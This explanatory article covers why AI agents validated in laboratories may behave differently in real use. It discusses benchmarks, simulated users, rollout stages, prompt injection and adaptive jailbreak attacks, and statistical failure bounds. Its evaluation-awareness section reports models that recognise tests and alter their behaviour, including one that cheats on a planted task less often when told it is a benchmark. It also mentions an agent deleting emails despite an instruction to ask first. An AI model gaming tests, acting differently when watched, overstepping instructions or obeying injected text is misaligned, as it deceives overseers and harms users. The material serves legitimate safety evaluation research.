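# Disclosing and field-testing AI agents that have been validated only in the laboratory

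## What does it mean to validate an agent only in the laboratory?

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools such as a web browser, files or a person's accounts. A chatbot can draft an email, but an agent can also send it from the person's account and add the meeting it arranged to their calendar. Developers test agents before selling them, mostly through laboratory validation, which means testing in conditions the developer controls. How far the results hold once people hand over their own accounts matters more for agents than for chatbots, because an agent can make a payment or send a message by mistake.

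ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released on 17 July 2025, is a well-documented early case. It combined a remote browser, a terminal for running code and connections to outside services such as Google Drive, and users could log it into their email or bank accounts. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) gives sample requests that include briefing the user on client meetings in their calendar and buying ingredients for a Japanese breakfast for four. Newer personal agents of the same type include Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots, both mentioned in *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026).

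*ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) contains much of what OpenAI knew about the agent on launch day. A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model or product, describing its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI had trained the agent to ask its user before any step that changes something in the world, such as completing a purchase or sending an email. In tests, the agent asked before 100% of financial transactions and 99.9% of high-stakes messages. In the wider test of actions that called for confirmation, it asked 91.0% of the time. OpenAI considered that figure an underestimate because many of the counted failures were errors in the test itself.

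The results were less reassuring for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page, to make it act against its user. On synthetic examples in a text browser, the model ignored irrelevant instructions and attempts to extract data 99.5% of the time. With the visual browser, it resisted 67% of attacks in which it had to fetch private information before leaking it. The newer version of Operator, OpenAI's earlier browsing agent, had scored 75% on that test.

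OpenAI also tested the agent by hand on eight tasks chosen for their high risk of accidentally sharing sensitive data, and it passed all eight. This is weak evidence, because an agent that leaked data in 30% of such tasks would still pass all eight about 6% of the time (0.7⁸). The leak rate in everyday use may well be lower, but it can't be estimated from eight hand-picked tasks. None of these tests could show which accounts people would connect or what they would approve without reading.

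### The model, the product and the tested range

People buy an agent product, which combines a model with tools, memory, permissions, an interface and safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with contributions from over 100 experts, illustrates the difference between a model and a system with GPT-5 and ChatGPT. GPT-5 is a model that processes text, images and audio, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and other applications.

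Testing a model alone can overstate or understate the risk of the product. The 67% above comes from a test of the model's behaviour alone, as OpenAI stated in the card. The product also had automated monitors and filters, requests for confirmation, and a "watch mode" that paused the agent in sensitive places, such as an email account, when the user stopped watching. Those layers may stop many attacks that fool the model, but the number stopped can't be worked out from the 67%. On the other hand, OpenAI warned that a successful injection could do more damage than in its earlier products because this agent could reach more tools at once. For example, a hostile page is more dangerous when the agent browsing it can also reach the user's files.

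*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) argues that an agent's score also reflects the wording of the task, the tool interfaces, the files on the disk and the mock services that stand in for real ones. A failure may therefore come from a broken test rather than from the agent. An agent with a good average score may also be unacceptable for a job if it occasionally fails. Set-up errors do reach published results. In September 2026, OpenAI (2026) revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, after a misconfiguration in the earlier runs. A week later, it added an appendix on dots to the same model's system card, describing them as "built on existing model and agent capabilities". How much of the older evidence applies to such a product depends on what the new parts change.

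An agent's operating envelope is the range of tasks, users, permissions and surroundings for which someone has tested it. This is narrower, often much narrower, than the range the product allows, because a user can connect an account or phrase a request that no tester thought of. A developer can partly close this gap by restricting the product. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent with memory switched off, so that an injected instruction could not extract what ChatGPT remembered about the user, and limited the terminal's network access to downloading images and certain datasets. It said it might revisit both decisions. If a developer lifts such a restriction, the product is outside its operating envelope until someone tests it again, even if the model has not changed.

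### Kinds of laboratory test

A **benchmark** is a fixed set of tasks with a standard scoring method, used to compare different systems or successive versions of one. Its scores are reliable only if the answer key is correct. ChatGPT agent did worse than an earlier OpenAI model on SimpleQA, a set of four thousand factual questions, but OpenAI investigated and found cases where the agent's more thorough research had exposed possible flaws in the grading.

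A **sandbox** is a closed environment, such as a copy of a computer with a fake mailbox and a fake shop, in which an agent can act without affecting anything outside. A developer can observe whole sequences of actions, including destructive ones, and reset everything afterwards. But the sandbox's builders have to supply every detail, and they make mistakes. El Filali and Bedar describe tasks that omit a file path the grader relies on, so the test measures how well the agent guesses.

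A **simulated user** is a script or a second AI model that plays the customer. It gives the agent a request, answers the agent's questions and may change the request during the conversation, so a developer can run thousands of conversations overnight. The simulated user has only the knowledge, moods and habits that its designers gave it or that its model happens to produce.

**Red-teaming** is a search for failures by people or automated systems acting as adversaries. Several cybersecurity organisations attacked ChatGPT agent with prompt injections before its release, and OpenAI turned scenarios from red-teaming into one of its standing tests. Unlike a benchmark, a red team can adapt to the system it is testing, but Bengio and colleagues caution that finding no failures does not show that the risk is low. The result can also depend on who is on the team, how many rounds they run and which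 tools the model can use.

### From the laboratory to the public

Several stages lie between these tests and a product that anyone can buy. Developers do not always use all of them, or in this order.

| Stage | What happens | What stays out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | The agent runs on real inputs; the developer records its proposed actions and carries out none of them | What would have followed from each action |
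| Staff use | Employees of the developer use the agent for real work | People who know little about how agents fail |
| Limited pilot | A small group of outsiders gets access, often with narrower permissions | Rare failures, and users unlike the volunteers |
| Staged rollout | Access widens step by step, with a decision at each step on whether to go on | The habits of groups not yet admitted |
| General release | Every eligible customer can use the agent | Failures that nobody notices or reports |

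Shadow mode suits single decisions better than long tasks. Suppose an agent reads a real message about a double-booked evening and proposes asking a restaurant for a later table. Nobody sends the request, so the restaurant never answers, and the developer doesn't learn how the agent would have handled the answer. The developer can make up a reply, but the rest of the run is then a simulation.

Staff use is a regular stage at the largest developers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate safeguards for research in sandboxes, internal deployment and external deployment, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on internal deployment. Employees bring real work and real deadlines, which no sandbox has. They also tend to know what a prompt injection is and can ask the agent's developers for help when something goes wrong, so their experience is probably better than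 an outside user's would be.

A field test is a planned trial with real users, accounts or surroundings, and it has limits, measurements and rules for stopping. Not every pilot qualifies. If a developer opens a "preview" to any subscriber who wants it and keeps no systematic record of what goes wrong, it exposes the public to risk and learns little from doing so.

The same is largely true of a staged rollout, because companies widen access gradually for reasons that have little to do with safety. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said dots was offered only to Pro subscribers at first because the agents need a lot of computing power and because a limited start would help the company and its users learn how people use them. When OpenAI extended access to the Plus plan on 2 December 2026, it credited efficiency gains. Only the second of Altman's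 reasons makes the rollout a source of evidence, provided that what the company learns can also delay the next step.

"Laboratory only" is a matter of degree because there are many stages between laboratory testing and field use. ChatGPT agent, for example, is a mixed case. Its browser controls came from Operator, which outside users had already tried in a research preview, and one of its benchmarks used conversations that OpenAI had made to resemble real traffic. But the combination of tools was new, and OpenAI named terminal access and a broader user reach as new risks. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether a particular use has been tested in the field than whether the whole product has. An agent might have months of field experience filling in web forms, but none doing so while it also has access to somebody's email.

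### How official texts state the problem

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addresses this problem in one sentence of its AI Risk Management Framework, a guide to managing the risks of AI systems. In the chapter *Framing Risk* (2023), NIST writes that measurements in a laboratory or controlled environment may yield important insights before deployment, but may differ from the risks that emerge in "operational, real-world settings". NIST doesn't say how large the difference would be or in which direction, and an agent could in principle behave better in ordinary use than in tests that try to provoke failures.

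Other passages in the chapter support the sentence. Some risks are latent when a developer first measures them and increase as the system adapts. A company that puts someone else's model to a specific use may face risks that the model's developer did not foresee, and the developer often has no information about how customers may use the system. NIST is now revising the framework, following an instruction in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. According to a note added later to NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the instruction concerned references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, which do not affect the point about laboratories.

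Bengio and colleagues more bluntly describe an "evaluation gap", in which performance in tests before deployment "does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk". They describe systems that perform impressively in controlled settings but less well outside them, and say that some harms appear only in deployment.

The second of their two main examples supports the claim more directly than the first. In the first, researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed. But the researchers caught those errors with their own controlled experiments, so the example is better evidence that the usual benchmarks were the wrong tests than that no laboratory test could have worked. In the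 second example, which comes from a medical setting, models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

Both examples concern systems that answer questions, not agents that act. Bengio and colleagues say that evaluations of agents have similar limitations. Their review covers work published before December 2025, so it could not draw on experience with the personal agents of the following autumn, but their general argument does not depend on any one product. People can put a general-purpose system to so many uses that nobody can write a test for every way it might fail. Small changes also matter. For example, researchers have got past a model's safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense. In mature safety-critical industries, a system often has to meet a numerical threshold for reliability before it enters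 service. Computer scientists cannot yet offer robust assurances of that kind for AI, which is one reason Bengio and colleagues include field-testing among the methods of assessing risk, alongside benchmarks and red-teaming.

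## Why can an agent behave differently in real use?

An agent can pass a test and then fail in someone's account even though its software hasn't changed. Its actions depend on the request, the data it finds, the people who answer it and the tools it can reach, and in a laboratory these all differ from those in real use. Most of the differences make an agent look better in the laboratory than it is in use, but some make it look worse. Researchers have measured the effects of a few differences well, particularly the effect of real users, but have hardly measured others.

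### Tasks missing from the test set

Developers tend to choose test tasks that a computer can grade, which usually have a clear goal and one right answer. Much of what people ask agents to do in real use has neither.

Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *From Controlled to the Wild*, describe the problem for penetration-testing agents, which look for security weaknesses in a computer system with its owner's permission. Benchmarks typically give such an agent a single goal, such as finding a hidden piece of text or running its own code on a machine. The owner of a real system wants to know about all the serious weaknesses, and nobody has a full list of them. The agent must choose where to look and which leads to abandon, so an agent that is good at reaching a set goal may still be poor at the job. If the benchmark's answer key is incomplete, an agent can also lose marks for reporting a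 real weakness that the testers missed. Conde and colleagues propose a better way of testing but do not measure how far performance drops on open-ended targets.

*The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what simpler tests miss. It describes a simulated online shop for computer parts, for which people with customer-support experience wrote 150 tasks. The best model tested, GPT-5.2, failed about 40% of them. The stronger models mostly failed where a request left something unsaid. For example, GPT-5 had to find support tickets that belonged under "returns". In one, a parent asked for a refund for something their son had bought without permission and mentioned that the package had arrived. GPT-5 retrieved the ticket but didn't infer that it was a return. Newer models would probably do better on these tasks. But this was itself a laboratory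 test, and it caught the failure only because someone had thought to write that ticket.

### Users who leave things out

The most striking measurements of the gap between laboratory and real use concern users. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help ordinary people decide what to do about a medical problem. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home. Each person played the patient in up to two scenarios.

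When the models received the full text of a scenario, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They chose the right action about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher.

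The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because people had not told them enough. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the first message left out part of the scenario, and only seven of those users added more symptoms later. Many people also left a correct suggestion out of their final answer. The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

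Neither exam questions nor simulated patients predicted real users' results well. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions while its users scored below 20%. When Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with language models playing the patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their results on each scenario had no relationship to those of real people.

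This study's data come from August to October 2024, so its chatbots are old. They also gave advice without acting on it, and the participants were pretending to have symptoms. An agent with access to someone's medical records would depend less on what the person remembers to mention. But an agent may also act on an incomplete request before the user notices that anything is missing.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent's performance with real and simulated users. It used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from the customers of an airline and a shop. A language model normally plays the customer. In this study, 451 people played the customer on 165 tasks, and their results were compared with those from 31 simulated users working with the same agent (GPT-5.2). The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time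 with people. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, reaching up to 77.8%.

The simulated customers were generally easier to serve than people. Of the messages people wrote, 29% were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's in the same role, and 15.3% were polite, compared with 49%. Simulators also tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers at once, while people often gave them only when asked. But simulators were not easier in every way. GPT-4o switched to a new approach in 19.1% of its messages, compared with 8.4% for people, so simulators may already exaggerate how often customers do this.

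It is hard to make simulators more realistic. When Zhou and colleagues told one model about the differences they had found and asked it to act accordingly, its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point index. Researchers also disagree about what it means when an agent scores lower with a specialised simulator. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated environments, cites work in which simulators trained on real conversations made assistants look substantially worse, and takes this as a sign of weaknesses that cooperative simulators had hidden. Zhou and colleagues also found that four specialised simulators lowered the agent's score, but they attribute this to the simulators' trouble following a complicated role, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that a simulator is more realistic.

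Simulated users can also make an agent look worse than it is. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran 18 of the shop tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, using GPT-4o as the agent. With Americans, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had failed in all five simulated runs, but only 39% of the time on tasks it had completed in three of the five. Each figure comes from three tasks, and part of the gap between 0% and 30.8% may be luck, because an agent can fail a task five times in a row and still sometimes succeed at it. The agent also succeeded more often with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%) than with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%), a difference that an average would hide. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI.

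### Graders that miss what people want

Automated graders check a proxy for good work. In τ-bench, the main check is whether the shop's or airline's database ends up in the expected state. Zhou and colleagues asked participants whether the agent had done the job. Participants rated 70.6% of the conversations that failed the automated check as successes, and 33% of those that passed as failures or partial successes. Some of the disagreement arises because a completed task and a correct refusal can receive the same pass-or-fail mark.

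Programming offers a clearer comparison because software projects already have maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects. An agent solves a problem if its patch (a proposed change to the code) passes a set of automated tests. METR asked four maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 patches by AI agents without telling them who had written each one. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by humans that the projects had accepted years before.

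The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR scaled the agents' results so that 68% acceptance counted as 100%. An agent with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. On this scale, the agents scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automated tests. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other parts of the program or did not fix the original problem.

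The agents may still have been capable of acceptable work. They had one attempt each, while human programmers normally revise a patch after comments, and METR expects that better prompting would solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI has pointed out that tests from real projects often check for one particular fix and may reject another that works. METR found this in only one of the 27 problems it checked, so in its sample the tests were much more often too lenient.

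### Accounts and websites that change

A real mailbox, unlike the fake one in a sandbox, contains years of odd leftovers, and other people keep changing it. The agent's plan can become wrong within minutes. A colleague may move a meeting while the agent is still inviting people to it, or a shop may sell its last item between the search and the purchase.

Even small irregularities in stored data can cause failures. One customer in the shop built by Ritchie and colleagues asked about graphics cards from "Vortex Labs", but the database spelled the brand as one word. Three models searched for the name with a space, found nothing and told the customer that the shop did not carry the cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the empty result as suspicious and searched another way. This example tests untidy data. There is much less evidence about data that changes during a task. Conde and colleagues suggest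 an experiment that repeats security tests while the target changes, either because the agent has altered it or its owner has repaired a weakness, but they report no failure rate.

### Long sessions

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once. Every web page and tool result that an agent reads adds to that text. When it grows too long, the product usually drops or summarises the older parts, which can remove an instruction from the start of the session. This is the usual explanation for why an agent deleted messages from its user's inbox in 2026 despite an instruction to ask first.

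An agent also has more chances to make mistakes in a longer task. If it got each step right 99% of the time, it would complete ten steps without a mistake in 90% of attempts, but a hundred steps in only 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰). Agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so real results may be better than this. Bengio and colleagues report that general-purpose systems still have difficulty recovering from basic errors in longer workflows.

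An agent can lose track of an instruction in a short task too. Ritchie and colleagues told Kimi K2 Turbo that the date was 15 September 2025 and asked for orders from the last week of August. It searched August 2024, then described the results as orders from 2025. Someone checking the answer would easily catch this mistake, but it is harder to catch at step 40 of an overnight task.

Companies have often dealt with this by keeping tasks short. A 2025 survey by Pan and colleagues, which Ritchie and colleagues cite, found that 68% of agents in commercial use ran for at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. Newer products have moved away from that limit. OpenAI describes its dots as "always-on" agents, and an afternoon's test can cover only a small part of how such an agent works.

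### Attackers who adapt

A fixed set of attacks tests how well an agent resists known tricks. After release, attackers can change their attacks based on how the agent responds, and keep trying until one works.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two separate tests. One uses a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get past a model's refusals. The other uses automated attackers that adjust their approach over several messages, and the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of a set number of attempts. This stricter score falls as the number of attempts rises, so it is closer to the conditions of public use.

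A high average resistance rate can make an agent look safer than it is. In OpenAI's tests of prompt injection, resistance rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. If every attack had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one success after about 18 attempts at the old rate and about 330 at the new one. That is a large improvement, but an automated attacker can easily make 330 attempts. Real attacks are also not independent, because people copy what works. OpenAI used its automated attacker, GPT-Red, in both training and testing, so the score may partly reflect familiarity with that attacker's style. Results from attackers that OpenAI kept out of training, and from the outside company Gray Swan, are therefore more informative.

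### Permissions wider than those tested

The damage from a mistake depends on what the agent has permission to do. In the tests by Ritchie and colleagues, one customer asked about graphics cards and added that the name under her account "should be set to Sarah Kim". She was identifying herself, but GPT-5 took this as a request to change the name. An agent that can only read customer records would respond with a puzzling message, but one that can also edit them would change somebody's account.

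An agent's risks also depend on which permissions its user combines. A user who can connect ten services to an agent can choose among 1,023 combinations (2¹⁰ − 1), even before distinguishing read access from write access. Some combinations create risks that no single permission has alone. For example, an agent that only reads email might see a false invoice, and one that only makes payments might pay a bill its user has approved, but an agent that does both could pay the false invoice. Developers can test the most dangerous combinations and block others, but they can't test them all, and users have a reason to connect more accounts because each one makes the agent more useful.

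### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change its behaviour. Test environments often contain clues, such as an invented company, unusually tidy files or a tempting chance to cheat. If a model behaves well because it has spotted the clues, the result is weaker evidence of how it will behave without them.

Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurements in 2025, according to Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*. They showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The standard score for this task, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The best results were 0.83 overall and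 0.95 on agent transcripts.

Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 746 newer transcripts and 12 models. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. All the models they checked also tended to judge transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use, so a careless choice of transcripts can distort the scores and even change which model ranks highest. In these experiments, the researchers asked the models directly whether they were looking at a test. A model that can answer correctly when asked might never consider the question while working.

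Developers often look for evaluation awareness in a model's written reasoning, which probably misses a lot of it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined the internal activity of six models with downloadable weights in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. A simple classifier could partly separate test prompts from ordinary ones in every model, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best point. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's written answers showed no sign of awareness. The test prompts were benchmark questions and the ordinary ones were real chats, so the classifier may also have picked up other differences between them.

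Recent system cards report high rates of evaluation awareness. Anthropic described the rates for Claude Mythos 5 as significant and "not always verbalized", and reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. In the newest figures, 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's transcripts from automated behavioural audits contained internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a choice it made, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the Mythos 5.2 card gives little idea of whether this made the choices better or worse, or by how much.

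There is some direct evidence that awareness of being tested changes behaviour. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, write that it has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether models behave as their developers intend. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a planted opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only slightly, from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary benchmark task with a flaw in it, so it does not behave well in every test.

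Awareness of being tested can lower a model's score as well as raise it. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave badly because it has worked out that a simulation has no real consequences. OpenAI describes how a model could correctly recognise an alignment test but wrongly conclude that it should follow every instruction, including dangerous ones. Developers therefore can't correct for awareness by subtracting a fixed amount from the results.

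A very good result is harder to interpret if the agent can tell it is being tested. In its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR warned that it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because the models might have learned to hide them. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model so often stated that it was in a test.

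### When the laboratory is harsher than real use

Some laboratory results are worse than what an ordinary customer is likely to see, because red-teamers look for rare and hostile situations and developers fill their tests with cases that earlier models got wrong. OpenAI built one set of tests for Astra from difficult real conversations and cautioned that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". It also ran these tests without the finished product's safeguards.

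Suppose a model fails 20% of difficult test cases, and one real conversation in 10,000 is equally difficult. If it handled all the others correctly, it would fail in one real conversation in 50,000. Real users can also help an agent succeed where it would fail with a scripted user. Bean and colleagues saw some participants steer a chatbot away from its mistakes.

A poor result on a hard test doesn't mean that a product will often fail in real use. A good result doesn't set an upper limit on failures either, because testers make the test hard only in ways they have thought of. An agent that resists every hostile web page may still book the wrong flight for a customer who forgot to mention the year. Scale also matters, because a failure that occurs in one of every 50,000 conversations would happen about 2,000 times in 100 million conversations.

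### What better laboratories could remove

Better laboratories could remove some of these causes almost entirely and others only in part.

| Cause | What a better laboratory can do | What it can't reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Missing tasks | Add requests that people made to earlier products | Uses that people invent after release |
| Real users | Pay people from varied backgrounds to take part | People with their own money or health at stake |
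| Faulty graders | Ask experts to check samples of passes and failures | Agreement where experts themselves differ |
| Changing accounts | Alter the data while the agent works | The replies of real colleagues and shops |
| Long sessions | Run tests for days and check early instructions | Months of use in one account |
| Adaptive attackers | Let outside attackers revise their methods | Attackers who start after release |
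| Wider permissions | Test risky combinations and block the rest | Every combination that users create |
| Evaluation awareness | Make tests look more like real use | Certainty that the model hasn't noticed |

Faulty graders are the easiest problem to fix. Conde and colleagues recommend that experts regularly review findings that don't match the answer key and add the correct ones to it. This takes skilled labour but no access to real customers. Long sessions can also be tested without real customers, and the main obstacle is the cost of running an agent for days.

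Simulated users can improve, and researchers have started to test them separately from the agents. *UserProxyBench* (2026) scores whether simulated users follow their instructions, and finds that their most common failure hardly shows in the agent's score. A simulated user can follow instructions without behaving like a person, though. Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers use simulators for broad comparisons, then check the conclusions by giving people a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. This would catch many of the problems that Bean and colleagues found, at a fraction of the cost of a full human study. It would not show how people behave when frightened or in a hurry, since paid participants have little to lose.

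Laboratory tests can't cover new uses and new attackers, because both are partly responses to the product's release. Developers can, however, limit permissions to the combinations they have tested, though this makes the product less useful. Evaluation awareness may get harder to deal with over time. Developers can replay real conversations or remove obvious clues, but newer models have been better at recognising tests, and a model that shows no sign of suspicion may still have noticed. Checking whether it behaves the same way outside the laboratory requires comparing its test results with records of what it did in real use.

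## How well can tests before release predict failures after it?

If an agent passes every test, its developer can calculate an upper bound on its failure rate, but that bound is often higher than people expect and applies only to tasks like those in the test. Developers have therefore begun to forecast failure rates from records of real conversations, with mixed results.

### What a clean record shows

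Suppose an agent completes n independent test tasks without a failure, and that it has the same unknown chance p of failing each one. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

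The rule has long been familiar in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications, or who had not yet had a disaster themselves. The paper gives the rule for n above 30 because the approximation is too rough for smaller samples. For the eight hand-picked tasks that ChatGPT agent passed before its launch, 3/n is 37.5%, but the exact bound is 31%.

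An agent that completes 3,000 test tasks without a failure could therefore still fail up to 0.1% of the time. If people gave it, for example, 10 million tasks a day, up to 10,000 would fail daily. The developer would need 30 million test tasks without a failure to lower that bound to one failure a day. A single failure among the original 3,000 would raise the bound from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

The bound of 10,000 failures a day is the highest rate that the test can't rule out, and the true rate may be far lower. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several bounds makes the result even more pessimistic. For example, if a developer tests for ten kinds of failure and sees none in 3,000 trials for each, the ten bounds add up to 1%, but it is very unlikely that all ten true rates are as high as their bounds.

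### Succeeding every time

Small failure rates add up over long tasks and long periods of use. In the earlier hundred-step example, an agent that gets 99% of steps right completes the task 37% of the time. To complete it 95% of the time, the agent would need to get 99.95% of steps right. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take about 6,000 steps without an error. Similarly, someone who gives an agent 20 tasks a week, each with a 0.1% chance of failure, has about a 65% chance of at least one failure within a year.

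Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, proposed a measure for this problem called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks in a benchmark. Programmers often use a similarly named measure, pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@k suits code, because automated tests can pick out the attempt that worked, but not customer service, where a customer who asks for a refund wants the first attempt to be right.

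To estimate pass^k, a tester runs a task n times, counts the c successes and works out what share of all possible groups of k runs contain only successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Suppose an agent succeeds in six of eight runs. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight runs, and 15 of them contain only successes, so pass^4 is 21%. Its pass@4 is 100%, because any four of the eight runs include at least two successes.

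When Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4o on τ-bench's retail tasks, it succeeded about 61% of the time on one attempt, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at the same task, was only about 25%. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so the agent must have been fairly dependable on some tasks and poor on others. A developer could use that information to decide which tasks to let the agent do.

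Newer, more capable models than GPT-4o have not necessarily been much more dependable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released over 24 months and found large gains in capability but only small gains in reliability. The study appeared in February 2026, so it doesn't cover the newest models. It also measured consistency separately from success. On its scale, an agent that always fails the same tasks is perfectly consistent, while one that succeeds half the time on every task scores zero. The first agent may be easier to use safely, because its owner can learn which tasks not to give it.

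Repeating a task under the same conditions misses many of the failures that occur in practice. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) points out that τ-bench measures consistency but doesn't introduce faults or change the inputs. Rabanser and colleagues reran tasks with tools that timed out, reordered data fields and reworded requests, then compared the success rates with those under normal conditions. They left the severity of harm out of their overall score because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

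### The case of driverless cars

In the best-known calculation of this kind, *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock estimated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2016.

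That is the most favourable case, because it assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles it would take to measure a death rate equal to that of human drivers to within 20%. It would take 96 deaths, which at that rate means 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. A safer car would need even more miles, because deaths would be rarer. Less severe events are much easier to measure because they happen more often. A few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a car causes no more injuries than human drivers do.

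Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would need other evidence besides test drives. Aviation's standard is even stricter. Rabanser and colleagues cite a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and demonstrating that by flying alone would take about three billion hours without such an error.

Developers can test agents faster than cars because they can run an agent in thousands of sandboxes at once, while a car has to drive its test miles at ordinary speeds. Thirty million test tasks would be expensive but possible. The main difficulty is making those tasks independent of one another and similar to real use.

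### Why the assumptions usually fail

The rule of three assumes that every trial is an independent draw from the situations the agent will meet after release. Test suites rarely meet this assumption. Suppose a developer makes 3,000 tasks by writing 100 scenarios and making 30 versions of each with different names and dates. If the agent's success depends mostly on the scenario, the developer has closer to 100 independent trials than 3,000, and the bound is closer to 3% than 0.1%.

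Repairs also weaken the evidence. A developer that corrects each failure and reruns the same tasks until they all pass has fitted the agent to those tasks, so the passes don't count as 3,000 new clean trials. The developer would need new tasks to learn how well the agent does elsewhere.

Failures also come in clusters after release. If an airline redesigns its booking page, every copy of an agent may fail on it the same morning. The average failure rate over a year could still be within the bound, but the developer and the airline would have to deal with thousands of failures at once.

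Unrepresentative tests are a more serious problem, because running more of them doesn't help. Suppose 1% of real requests are of a kind no tester thought of, and the agent fails at all of them. Even 30 million clean tests of the familiar kinds would not reveal the problem. At 10 million tasks a day, it would cause 100,000 failures a day, ten times the number the 3,000 clean tests seemed to allow.

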